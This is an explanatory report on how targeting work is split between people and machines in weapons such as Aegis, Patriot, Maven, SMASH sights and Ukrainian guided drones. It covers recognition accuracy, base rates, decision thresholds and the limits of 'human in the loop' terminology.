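# Splitting perception, decision and action between humans and AI in targeting systems

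## How targeting work is divided between people and machines

A targeting system is the set of sensors, computers, weapons and people that an armed force uses to find an object, identify it, decide whether to attack it and carry out the attack. A person, a machine or both can do each of these jobs, and the split varies widely between weapons. Here, an engagement means firing a weapon at a particular target, and a track is a system's running record of one detected object, with its position, speed and assigned identity.

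### An unknown track approaches a ship

The U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), a training manual on the radars that direct a ship's weapons, describes an invented engagement under the heading *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*. A guided-missile cruiser is about 300 nautical miles off a hostile country when a receiver picks up a radar emission from the direction of the coast. The ship's equipment compares the emission with a stored library of known radars and almost at once matches it to the radar of a type of attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. Moments later, the long-range search radar picks up a faint return. The two readings fix the aircraft's position, and another radar then supplies its altitude, course and speed. So far, the officer on watch has followed a display and told the captain.

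The aircraft's radar then stops sweeping and locks on to a single target, a sign that a missile launch is imminent. The officer applies the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a crew may shoot, judges the intent hostile and selects a surface-to-air missile. A computer calculates where the missile and aircraft will meet. The officer authorises the launch, and a fuse sets off the warhead when the missile is close enough to the aircraft.

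Some systems also let an operator stop an attack after launch. In Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, an operator can abort the missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work on such systems as an engineering psychologist.

Real tracks often give conflicting cues, unlike the aircraft in the manual. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) describes how experienced US Navy air-defence crews deal with them. The crews gave the most weight to six cues, in this order: where the aircraft came from, its response to IFF (identification friend or foe, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer), intelligence reports, altitude, distance from a civilian air lane, and radar emissions. They began with a guess about the kind of aircraft and checked the cues against it. When a cue did not fit, they might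 raise or lower their threat rating, but Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that anyone replaced the original guess. In about 36% of such cases, the crew member explained the cue in a way that made it fit. Any comparison with machines has to account for this weakness in human identification rather than assume an ideal observer.

### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

The standard way to take such a sequence apart comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They meant it for automated work of any kind, as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It has four stages:

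1. Acquiring information. On the cruiser, the receiver and the radars do this.
2. Analysing it. Here someone or something turns the returns into a track, classifies the track (what kind of object is it?) and identifies it (whose is it?).
3. Selecting a decision. The officer concludes that the aircraft is about to attack, and chooses to shoot it down.
4. Carrying out the action. The computer predicts the meeting point and the missile flies to it.

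Identifying a target is separate from deciding whether to attack it, because a crew can be sure that an aircraft is hostile and still have good reason to hold fire. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly fire for the US Congress, gives the example of a missile unit that recognises an enemy aircraft beyond the range of its missiles.

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, which researchers usually describe with a scale of levels. MITRE, an American research organisation, uses a five-level scale in its aviation work. At the lowest level, the person decides and acts alone. At the second, the system suggests and the person decides. At the third, the system selects an action and carries it out once the person agrees. At the fourth, it acts by itself unless the person vetoes the action. At the highest, the person does nothing. Longer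 scales exist, including a ten-level one by Parasuraman and his co-authors, but they do not match one another well. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) report that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, abandoned levels for military systems. Scharre and Horowitz themselves recommend asking which tasks the machine performs, which a single level for a whole weapon does not show.

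Aegis, the air-defence system on many US Navy ships, can automate some stages of targeting without automating others. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists its settings, which the Navy calls doctrines. One automatically sends IFF (identification friend or foe) queries to anything in a chosen area. Another assigns each track an identity based on its location, speed, course and IFF response. A third removes tracks from the display if they meet preset criteria for false tracks, such as weather clutter. These three don't fire weapons, and a crew can switch them on singly or together.

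Which stage is automated matters because some stages produce more errors than others. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, modern weapons almost always hit where the crew points them, and in the overwhelming majority of friendly-fire cases the crew pointed them at the wrong place. In US Army figures that the office reproduced, poor coordination accounted for 45% of 58 direct-fire friendly-fire incidents in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, and misidentification of the target accounted for 26%. A machine that only improves aim would not address poor coordination or misidentification.

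### Three architectures

Most arrangements in use or under discussion use one of three architectures. In aim assistance, a person picks the target and the machine points, times or guides the shot. In a recommendation architecture, software called a decision-support system proposes a target or action, and a person accepts or rejects it. In the third architecture, the machine itself starts the engagement. This architecture has two forms, which differ enough that the table lists them in separate rows. In supervised engagement, the machine fires according to preset criteria unless a person stops it. In unsupervised engagement, the machine selects and attacks a target after activation, and nobody can intervene.

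| Architecture | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying out the action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim assistance | Machine | Person | Person | Machine guides the missile on a person's order | Aegis with manual identification |
| Recommendation with approval | Machine | Machine; person may check | Machine proposes, person approves | Machine guides the missile on a person's order | Aegis in "Auto SM" |
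| Supervised engagement | Machine | Machine | Machine, by preset criteria; person can halt it | Machine | Aegis in "Auto-Special" |
| Unsupervised engagement | Machine | Machine | Machine, after a person launches it | Machine | Harpy |

Harpy is an Israeli loitering aircraft that searches for enemy radars and destroys them. CNAS's *If fully autonomous weapons are so valuable, then where are they?* (2014) described it as the only weapon then in use that searched for and destroyed targets over a wide area in this way.

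The other three rows all describe Aegis and draw on Kahn and colleagues' account. In Auto SM, named after the ship's Standard Missile, the system picks out threatening tracks and notifies the crew, who must then order the engagement. In Auto-Special, it fires at any threat within set parameters, and a crew member can halt it. The same ship, with the same radar and missiles, can switch from one architecture to another when somebody changes a setting, which makes it harder in practice to classify or regulate weapons by type.

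### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses different terms. Scharre and Horowitz define a person as "in the loop" when the machine performs a function for a time, then stops and waits for human input. A person is "on the loop" when the machine performs the function by itself while the person watches and can step in. A person is "out of the loop" when nobody can step in. In the table, aim assistance and recommendation keep a person in the loop, supervised engagement puts the person on the loop, and unsupervised engagement leaves the person out of the loop.

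Phrases such as "in the loop" are very important politically. US policy does not require a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), although officials often say it does.

Terms like "in the loop" are also coarse, because they cover officers who do very different amounts of the work. On one Aegis ship, an officer using manual identification weighs a track's position, speed, emissions and IFF response, calls it hostile and orders the shot. On another, the automatic settings are on. By the time the officer looks, the computer has found the track, labelled it hostile, flagged it as a threat and perhaps cleared other returns off the screen as clutter. This officer approves the shot but has done very little of the perceiving, and has no way to notice an object that the software removed from the display. MITRE's scale does separate the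 two cases, because it counts the decision as the system's when a person merely concurs.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues for abandoning the phrase and raises further objections to it. Whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which process the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on it if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Similarly, many would say that a pilot who "calls plays" for a group of uncrewed aircraft is on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regarded a person who gives only the initial order as out of it. The phrase also sets no threshold for how much the person must do, and it leaves out what people did earlier, in design and planning. Somebody chose to launch the Harpy at a particular place and time, and that choice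 may have involved more thought than the second officer's approval.

The labels reliably show what happens if the person does nothing. A system with a person in the loop does not fire, while one with a person on the loop does. This difference grows as time runs short. The labels don't show whether the person had the information, time or skill to judge well, and most of the evidence on human oversight concerns these factors. Kahn and colleagues cite one researcher's blunt claim that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew is in effect a fully automatic one.

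### Two ways to be wrong

A crew or machine making a targeting decision can err in two ways. The first is to engage something it should have spared, such as an airliner or an allied jet. Killing one's own or allied forces this way is called fratricide, and the Office of Technology Assessment attributes 35 of the 148 US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to it. The second is to spare something it should have engaged, which lets the attacker through. According to Liebhaber and Feher, two incidents led the Navy to study the subject. The crew of the USS Stark failed to identify a real threat in 1987, and the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat in 1988.

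Reducing wrongful engagements tends to increase missed attackers, and vice versa, because the evidence is usually ambiguous and someone has to decide how much is enough. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, *W* the harm of a wrongful engagement and *M* the harm of a missed attacker. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *W* from shooting and *p* × *M* from holding fire, so shooting is less harmful when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). If a missed attacker would do nine times the harm of a wrongful engagement, the threshold is 10%, and a crew that follows the rule will fire at tracks that are probably innocent. If a missed attacker would do only a quarter of the harm of a wrongful engagement, the threshold is 80%.

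Rules of engagement depend partly on how much damage a missed attacker could do. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts fighters that guard an aircraft carrier with fighters that cover a wide area. A single attacker that reaches the carrier can cripple it, so during hostilities the Navy treats an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show it is friendly or at least not a threat. Over a wide area, another layer of defence can deal with an intruder that the fighters miss, so pilots assume an unknown aircraft may be friendly until they have positive evidence that it is hostile.

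Identification friend or foe (IFF) shows how much that choice matters. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one tells a crew little, since the aircraft may be neutral, or friendly with a broken transponder. Yet Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual on what crews must do when they are short of time and get no correct reply: "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This is the carrier rule, and whoever is flying the silent aircraft bears the risk.

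Requiring very strong evidence before firing does not keep one's own side safe either. The Office of Technology Assessment warns that overly strict rules against friendly fire can lead to more deaths from enemy fire than they prevent. If the evidence stays the same, a stricter standard reduces mistaken attacks on friendly forces but lets more enemies escape attack, and a looser one does the opposite. Reducing both errors requires better information or better use of it, through a sharper sensor, a working radio or more time to look. Much of the case for automation rests on the hope that machines will provide these improvements.

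### Why militaries automate

Speed is the oldest reason for automating targeting work. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have a supervised automatic mode for attacks that leave a person too little time to respond. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles arrive too fast and require too many calculations for a person to work through each step.

Another reason to automate is the volume of data. Liebhaber and Feher describe a typical Aegis control room with more than 20 consoles and up to eight display formats, where crew members still copied critical data by hand onto a whiteboard or notepad. On land, the data consists largely of images and video. The Pentagon originally justified the project behind the Maven Smart System, its best-known targeting software, by citing a shortage of analysts to look at them. Automation can also save personnel, and it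 lets a weapon keep operating when an enemy jams its communications.

Very little of this began with machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. Question-and-answer IFF dates from the Second World War. Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s, ran most of the engagement by computer once a person gave the go-ahead. Patriot entered service in 1984 with an automatic mode, and one of its engineers told Hawley that the mode's logic came from Safeguard. Even threat assessment could be automated with hand-written rules. Liebhaber and Feher built an algorithm that imitated how crews weigh cues, and its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced officers and sailors, within the range by which the experts differed among themselves.

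Such rules work best where the situation is simple. Safeguard was meant to intercept a nuclear salvo at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be a warhead. Patriot operates in lower, far more crowded airspace that includes friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies found its logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle an unusual or ambiguous track.

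## Machine perception: detecting, classifying and identifying targets

Hawley's criticism of Patriot's automatic logic concerned perception, which means judging from sensor readings what an object is and whose it is. Software turns radar echoes or camera pixels into a track, then a class, then an identity, and an error at one step usually carries over into the next.

### From a sensor return to an identity

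Machine perception starts with detection. A radar picks up echoes from aircraft, but also from rain, waves, hills and birds, and its own electronics add noise. The software records a detection wherever the signal rises above a set threshold. A low threshold produces many false detections, but a high one causes the software to miss faint or distant objects.

Tracking links detections of the same object over time. The software predicts where each known object should appear on the next sweep and assigns each new return to the track it fits best. After a few sweeps, the software can estimate the object's speed and course. If two aircraft fly close together or cross paths, the software can assign one aircraft's identity to the other.

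Classification and identification draw on partly different evidence. Speed and altitude may be enough to tell a missile from an aeroplane, but they reveal little about who owns the object. Even a perfect photograph may not show who owns an aircraft when both sides fly the same type, as Russia and Ukraine do with the Su-27.

Video goes through similar steps. A model examines each frame, marks anything that resembles a class it has learned, adds a label and a score, and links the marks from frame to frame. The Maven Smart System shows potential targets inside a yellow box on the user's screen, and human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, described much cruder first versions to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.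 The algorithms that the team sent to Somalia assessed each frame separately, so the marks flickered on and off as an object was found in some frames and lost in others. They also flagged everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using them.

Engineers often say that a model "identifies" a truck when it has only classified the object as a truck, without establishing whose it is or who is inside. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes a case from 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the three men inside died, and the third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim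 of harm. If his account is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the fatal error was in deciding who was inside.

### Rule-based classification

Older air-defence systems classify and identify tracks using rules that engineers write by hand. These rules use inputs such as a track's speed, altitude, flight path, radar emissions and IFF reply. For example, one rule might classify any very fast track diving towards the battery as a missile, and another might identify any track with a valid IFF reply as friendly.

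Rules like these are easy to inspect. They give the same output for the same input, and after an accident investigators can find the condition that the track met. But the designer has to guess in advance what will be in the sky, and an object the designer did not anticipate gets whichever label its measurements fit. In 2003, for example, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and shot it down. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* lists the way Patriot classified targets among the causes. Engineers can tighten a rule to exclude such a jet, but the tighter rule may also exclude some real missiles.

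### How IFF works, and what silence means

IFF is an exchange between two radios. An interrogator, usually paired with a radar, sends a coded query towards a track, and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. The interrogator uses the reply's direction and timing to match it to the track. Military versions encrypt the exchange, so a transponder without the current key cannot produce a valid reply. Airliners' transponders answer unencrypted queries from air traffic control. Their replies are useful but weaker evidence because they contain nothing secret.

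An aircraft may fail to answer an IFF interrogation for several reasons. An enemy lacks the key, a civilian aircraft carries no military transponder, and a friend's transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with an old key. The interrogator on the ground or ship may also be faulty. According to Brookings, either the Tornado's transponder failed or the Patriot battery could not receive its signal. The cruiser USS Gettysburg had IFF faults before its crew shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024.

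A broken interrogator is worse than a broken transponder, because it makes every aircraft appear silent. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in 50 fails to answer and that no enemy ever answers correctly. Silence is then 50 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, which makes it fairly strong evidence that an aircraft is hostile. If the interrogator fails, friends and enemies are equally silent, so silence is no longer evidence of either. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will keep treating silence as 50-to-1 evidence that each friendly aircraft in range is hostile.

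### Learned image recognition

Hand-written rules suit a radar track, which reduces to a handful of numbers, but not a photograph of a tank, because the same tank can produce countless different patterns of pixels. Learned recognition uses examples instead of rules. People label many images, a training program adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and the model scores new images against the classes it has learned. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book.

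The model learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, which can include the scenery. According to the same review, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines because people there walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also performed poorly with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

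A change of viewing angle can have the same effect. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. The program performed well in perfect conditions. Its developers first gave it data from a sensor that searched at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. When they switched to data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right perhaps 25% of the time.

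More data of the right kind can fix such failures. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that when Maven's algorithms did badly in Ukraine in early 2022, American teams gathered new satellite images and pressed their contractors to retrain the models overnight. The retrained models began to find things. But the teams had long lines of Russian tanks to train on, and an armed force can't count on having so many examples. As Defense One points out, pedestrians are much easier to photograph from every angle than Chinese or Russian missiles. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic images generated from real ones.

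The two methods thus tend to fail differently. A hand-written rule fails at a boundary that somebody chose and can look up, while a learned model fails at a boundary that nobody chose and that engineers usually discover by testing or in the field. The methods can also work together in one system. The settings of Aegis include hand-written identification rules, and its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, describes it in *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) as a system that learns from every mission and so gets better at telling real threats from false alarms.

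### How accurate is recognition?

The best-known figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In that data, Maven recognised objects with roughly 60% accuracy, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy was under 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Livingstone (2026) repeats these figures in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, which Air Force Times also carried.

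People did clearly better on that measure, though they still got about one object in six wrong. The figures appear to concern classification, so they do not show how often people or algorithms would mistake a civilian's truck for a soldier's. They also include no human score for bad weather, where the gap could be wider or narrower than 24 points. Accuracy per object also does not measure how many objects each can process. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, says algorithms can exceed people at recognising objects at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy".

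Computer vision has advanced since 2024, so these numbers are out of date. They are hard to replace because recent official statements mostly concern speed and procedure. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's work on imagery in 2023, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says its models can tell an object from a non-object "with high accuracy". In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the agency's director measured the year's progress by the models' speed and reported an 80% improvement in latency. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the NGA has also drawn up formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, and that it had accredited two models by 2025. This work should produce the kind of measurement an outsider would want.

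CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since 2023–24, but the assessment it uses as the starting point concerns productivity. In that exercise series, about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Output per person can rise a hundredfold without the software identifying targets any more accurately.

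The more specific reports from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. Maven's developers retrained its algorithms to run on drones and recognise Chinese ships, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw a demonstration in summer 2025. The algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson concludes in Bateman and Manson that automatic target recognition "has not been successful on these drones". She told Hendrix that spray on the lens of a small drone boat sometimes made the algorithm lose track of a vessel. Much of the trouble came from late deliveries and from fitting the software to drones from many manufacturers, so the episode is weaker evidence about recognition itself than her conclusion might suggest.

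### Misplaced confidence, camouflage and decoys

A recognition model attaches a score to each label, and users tend to read the score as a probability. This is safe only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that labels with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time. Simpson was more worried by the Air Force program's calibration than by its accuracy, because the program was right about a quarter of the time but reported 90% confidence. "It was confidently wrong", he told Defense One, and he blamed the training data.

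Such errors are common because a model generally derives its scores from the classes it has seen. When shown an unfamiliar object, it may still divide its score among those classes and give the closest match a high score. Developers can correct the scores against test data, but the correction works only while new images resemble that data. When a wrong label has a high score, the operator doesn't get the warning to look again that a low score would give.

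Unlike weather, an enemy tries to mislead sensors. Camouflage makes real targets harder to detect, and decoys lead systems to label objects that aren't targets as hostile. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged (also reported by Air Force Times). He thought it was effective in massive offensives where the targets are not hidden. His figure is a practitioner's estimate, not a test result, but he sells the technology and has little reason to understate its performance.

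Deception also causes repeated errors. A decoy that fools a model once will probably fool it again on the next frame, and may fool every other drone that carries the same model. When this happens, a hundred detections of the decoy provide little more evidence of a real target than one detection does.

Some wrong targets involve no recognition error. A sensor can detect a building correctly while the database entry describing its use is years out of date, as reports suggest happened with the school that a US missile struck at Minab in Iran in 2026.

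### One classifier in different skies

An accuracy figure alone doesn't tell a crew how far to trust a "hostile" label. They also need the base rate, the share of tracks in the area that really are hostile. Bayes' rule combines the two. Let *h* be that share, *d* the detection rate (the chance that a hostile track gets a hostile label) and *a* the false-alarm rate (the chance that a friendly track gets one). The probability that a track with a hostile label really is hostile is then:

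*d* × *h* / (*d* × *h* + *a* × (1 − *h*))

A classifier's precision is the share of its hostile labels that are correct. It depends partly on how many of the tracks are hostile. Suppose a very good classifier has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If there is one hostile track among 1,000 friendly ones, the classifier will almost certainly detect it, but will also label about 10 friendly tracks hostile, so only about 9% of its hostile labels will be correct. If there are nine hostile tracks for every friendly one, about 99.9% of the same classifier's hostile labels will be correct.

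| Sky | Hostile tracks | Friendly tracks | Correct hostile labels | False hostile labels | Share of hostile labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly friendly | 1 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| Mostly hostile | 9 | 1 | 8.91 | 0.01 | 99.9% |
| Iraq, first 30 days, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 8.91 | 410 | 2% |

The last row applies the same imaginary classifier to real traffic. According to a Defense Science Board study cited by Brookings, the first 30 days of combat in Iraq in 2003 included 41,000 aircraft sorties but only nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter. A sortie isn't quite a track, and no single battery saw them all, so the 2% in that row is only an illustration. For even half of the hostile labels to be right in such traffic, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 4,600.

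The same arithmetic may explain two conflicting accounts of Maven's first trials. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into the trials, the algorithm recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of the detections in the early work in Somalia were wrong. These figures could both be right. Suppose that one patch of ground in 100 contains something of interest, and that the model flags 80% of those patches and 1% of the empty ones. About 55% of its flags will then be wrong. Neither account states exactly what its figure measures, so this is only a possible explanation.

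The base rate also affects calibration. If developers tune the classifier above on a test set that is half hostile, its confidence score of 99% for hostile labels will be correct on that set. In the mostly friendly sky, the correct score is 9%, but the classifier will still report 99% unless someone gives the software the new base rate.

A second source of evidence can make identification much more reliable. Suppose one track in 1,000 is hostile, and an enemy is 50 times as likely as a non-hostile aircraft to leave an IFF query unanswered. If a track labelled hostile also fails to answer, the probability that it is hostile rises from 9% to about 83%. This assumes that the two errors are unrelated, so it fails if the same fault causes both. It also fails if the interrogator is broken, in which case the probability is still 9%.

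### When a hostile label justifies firing

Whether 9%, or even 83%, is enough to shoot depends on the harm each error would cause. If C_f is the harm from hitting a friend and C_m is the harm from letting a hostile through (*W* and *M* in the earlier formula), the probability that the track is hostile must exceed C_f / (C_f + C_m) before firing, which is equivalent to odds above C_f / C_m.

In the mostly friendly sky, a hostile label means the odds that the target is hostile are about one to ten. Firing on the label alone is the less harmful choice only if missing a hostile would do more than ten times as much harm as hitting a friend. That could be true of a missile with a nuclear warhead, but hardly of a lone reconnaissance drone. In the mostly hostile sky, the odds are 891 to one, and firing makes sense unless hitting a friend would do more than 891 times as much harm as missing a hostile.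 Whether it is safe to fire on the same classifier's label therefore depends on the share of hostiles in the sky, even if the harm from each kind of error stays the same.

An officer can weigh these risks on the spot without putting numbers on them. A machine that applies the rule by itself needs the threshold beforehand, so someone must decide how much risk to friends or civilians is worth accepting to stop one attacker. A commander who sets a system to fire at anything above a certain speed on a certain heading still makes this choice, even without explicit probabilities, by accepting whatever mixture of friends and enemies meets those criteria.

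US planners already reason this way about a war at sea. Manson told Hendrix that people in the military had contrasted the sea, where a miss hits water, with a city, where it hits civilians. In Bateman and Manson, she relates the argument that weaker algorithms become acceptable once commercial ships have had time to leave an area, because nearly everything left is hostile. In the formula, clearing the area raises the base rate, and keeping civilians away lowers the expected harm from a stray shot. Both effects depend on the area really being clear. If a merchant ship misses the warning or an American vessel strays in, the system will still apply a threshold that was set for a sea without such ships.

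Design can also change C_m. Larry Lewis, a defence analyst quoted by Brookings, suggests that an uncrewed system should hold fire and move closer to check whether a threat exists, even though the enemy may destroy it. Losing a drone matters less than losing a crewed ship, so C_m falls and the probability needed to justify firing rises. Moving closer also provides better evidence for judging the track.

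## Systems in which AI aims and a person chooses the target

With aim assistance, a person judges whether an object is hostile and whether to attack it, so the machine does not have to apply a firing threshold. The person designates a target, usually by putting a marker on it in a sight or on a video screen. The machine then tracks the target by searching each new video frame for the closest match to a stored picture of it, and uses the track to time a shot or steer a weapon.

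Both kinds of help address the problem that targets move before a weapon can reach them. A rifle bullet takes about an eighth of a second to travel 100 metres, and a person running at 5 metres per second covers about 60 centimetres in that time. The problem is worse for drone pilots, because they also see the target late. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, puts the signal delay at two to three seconds, during which a truck at 50 km/h moves about 30 to 40 metres.

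### Rifle sights that time the shot

The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes SMASH, a family of computerised sights for ordinary rifles. The user identifies a target and locks on to it, and the sight tracks it and times the shot, according to Defense Advancement's *SMART SHOOTER Presents SMASH Fire Control Systems at Marine Exhibition*. A block in the trigger and pistol grip lets the gun fire only at the right moment, according to Shephard Media's *Singapore tests Smash rifle fire control system*. The soldier therefore perceives and decides, and the machine controls only the timing of the shot. The soldier can cancel the shot by releasing the trigger before the rifle fires.

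A Smart Shooter representative said the weapon fires "only when it's a guaranteed hit", according to *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army's Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (2020). But the company's brochure, *SMASH 3000* (2026), gives a first-round hit rate of 80% against moving targets at 100 metres, for both trainees and experienced shooters. With a standard red-dot sight, the rate was 20% for experienced shooters and zero for trainees. The brochure labels these numbers "sample test results", and a manufacturer has an incentive to choose a favourable sample.

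In September 2020, US Army soldiers at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland fired thousands of rounds to compare the SMASH 2000 with standard Army sights, under the supervision of an Army office, according to Shephard Media's *US Army puts SMASH 2000 to the test*. The Army awarded the sight's maker a $13 million contract in May 2025, Army Recognition reports. The contract suggests that the Army was satisfied with the sight, but it doesn't show how often soldiers hit their targets with it, as a published hit rate would.

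The Army wants the sight mainly for shooting down small drones, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army is officially adopting a ‘guaranteed hit’ smart scope*. Choosing the wrong target is less serious in this use than when shooting at people, because the mistake destroys a friendly drone rather than killing someone.

### Vehicle fire control

ATLAS is a US Army programme to speed up the work of crews in tanks and other vehicles. At a demonstration in October 2020, an Army official said that crews still worked by hand and had to repeat the whole process for each target (C4ISRNET, *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence*, 2020). ATLAS uses sensors and machine learning to automate parts of that process, but it does not fire by itself, according to SOFREP's *The Army’s ATLAS program isn’t building killer robots (yet)*. The machine and the crew therefore share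 perception, while the crew decides and fires. The crew can reject a target at any point before firing but cannot recall a shell afterwards.

The Army's main claim for ATLAS is about speed. According to Thompson (2020), who made the Army's video about the system, a crew can engage three targets in the time it would normally take to engage one. This is a developer's claim, and it doesn't cover how many shots hit or how many of the targets were the right ones. Crews could use the time saved to look longer at each target or to make three decisions in the time one used to take. Commanders will determine which through training and orders, but only the longer look would reduce mistaken choices.

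### Drones that fly the last stretch

Ukraine's most common home-built attack drones are small first-person-view models, which a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Many fail close to the target. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that cut the radio link within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Terminal guidance, which Ukrainians call last-mile navigation, lets the drone finish the flight without its pilot.

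NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. The pilot steered the drone and selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor confirmed that the drone had locked on. The pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself. On this drone model, the computer takes over for the last 500 metres. According to CSIS, one algorithm follows the target, another controls the flight, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

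In these systems, the pilot perceives and decides, and the machine carries out the attack. With VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot can adjust the drone's path slightly after lock-on, for example towards thinner armour, but only while the radio link lasts. Pilots need the guidance most where jamming is heaviest, which is also where they are most likely to lose the link and with it any ability to intervene. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. If a civilian car pulled up beside the target in that time, a pilot without a link could not stop or divert the drone.

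Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone said its drones strike only on an operator's command. Ihor Matviyuk said his company requires this "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". The companies also have a practical reason, since a person can mark a camouflaged vehicle that the software would overlook. But this policy still allows a system in which the operator gives the command before lock-on and can't withdraw it afterwards.

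### How much guidance improves drone hit rates

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. The estimate comes from interviews, not a measured trial. CSIS says this makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, but the ranges allow for anything from 3.5 to eight times. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones typically succeed 10–15% of the time but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%, so the best pilots have much less to gain from autonomous navigation.

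Success is loosely defined in these figures. Pilots expect the drone to land within a "reasonable" radius, which usually means hitting the tank but not necessarily its weak spot. Some of the improvement comes from drones that would otherwise have lost their signal and never arrived, rather than from better aim.

The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent of a similar rise, from 20% to 80%, based on preliminary results from one brigade that used the company's products. CSIS also interviewed him, so the two estimates may not be independent.

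The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) is much more sceptical. It quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years and still called the technology "raw". The manufacturer said that guidance usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but that small drones had trouble following moving targets and their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. The institute concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale in June 2025. CSIS's figures fit that conclusion, since Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones that year.

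Guided drones are now far more common. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, attack drones with a range of over 200 kilometres, in the three months to September 2026, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. NPR's demonstration showed a small drone locking on to a moving car and flying to it, although the manufacturer had said in 2025 that small drones had trouble with moving targets. Neither report gives a hit rate, and Militarnyi's *American Hornet* mentions misses in which the Hornet's automatic lock-on failed to allow for small obstacles. Guidance probably helps a great deal, particularly against jamming, but the only sources for the 80% figure are still people who build or use the drones.

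### Better aim at the wrong target

More accurate fire means fewer stray rounds that might hit someone nobody aimed at. But if the person has chosen the wrong target, better aim makes the weapon more likely to destroy it.

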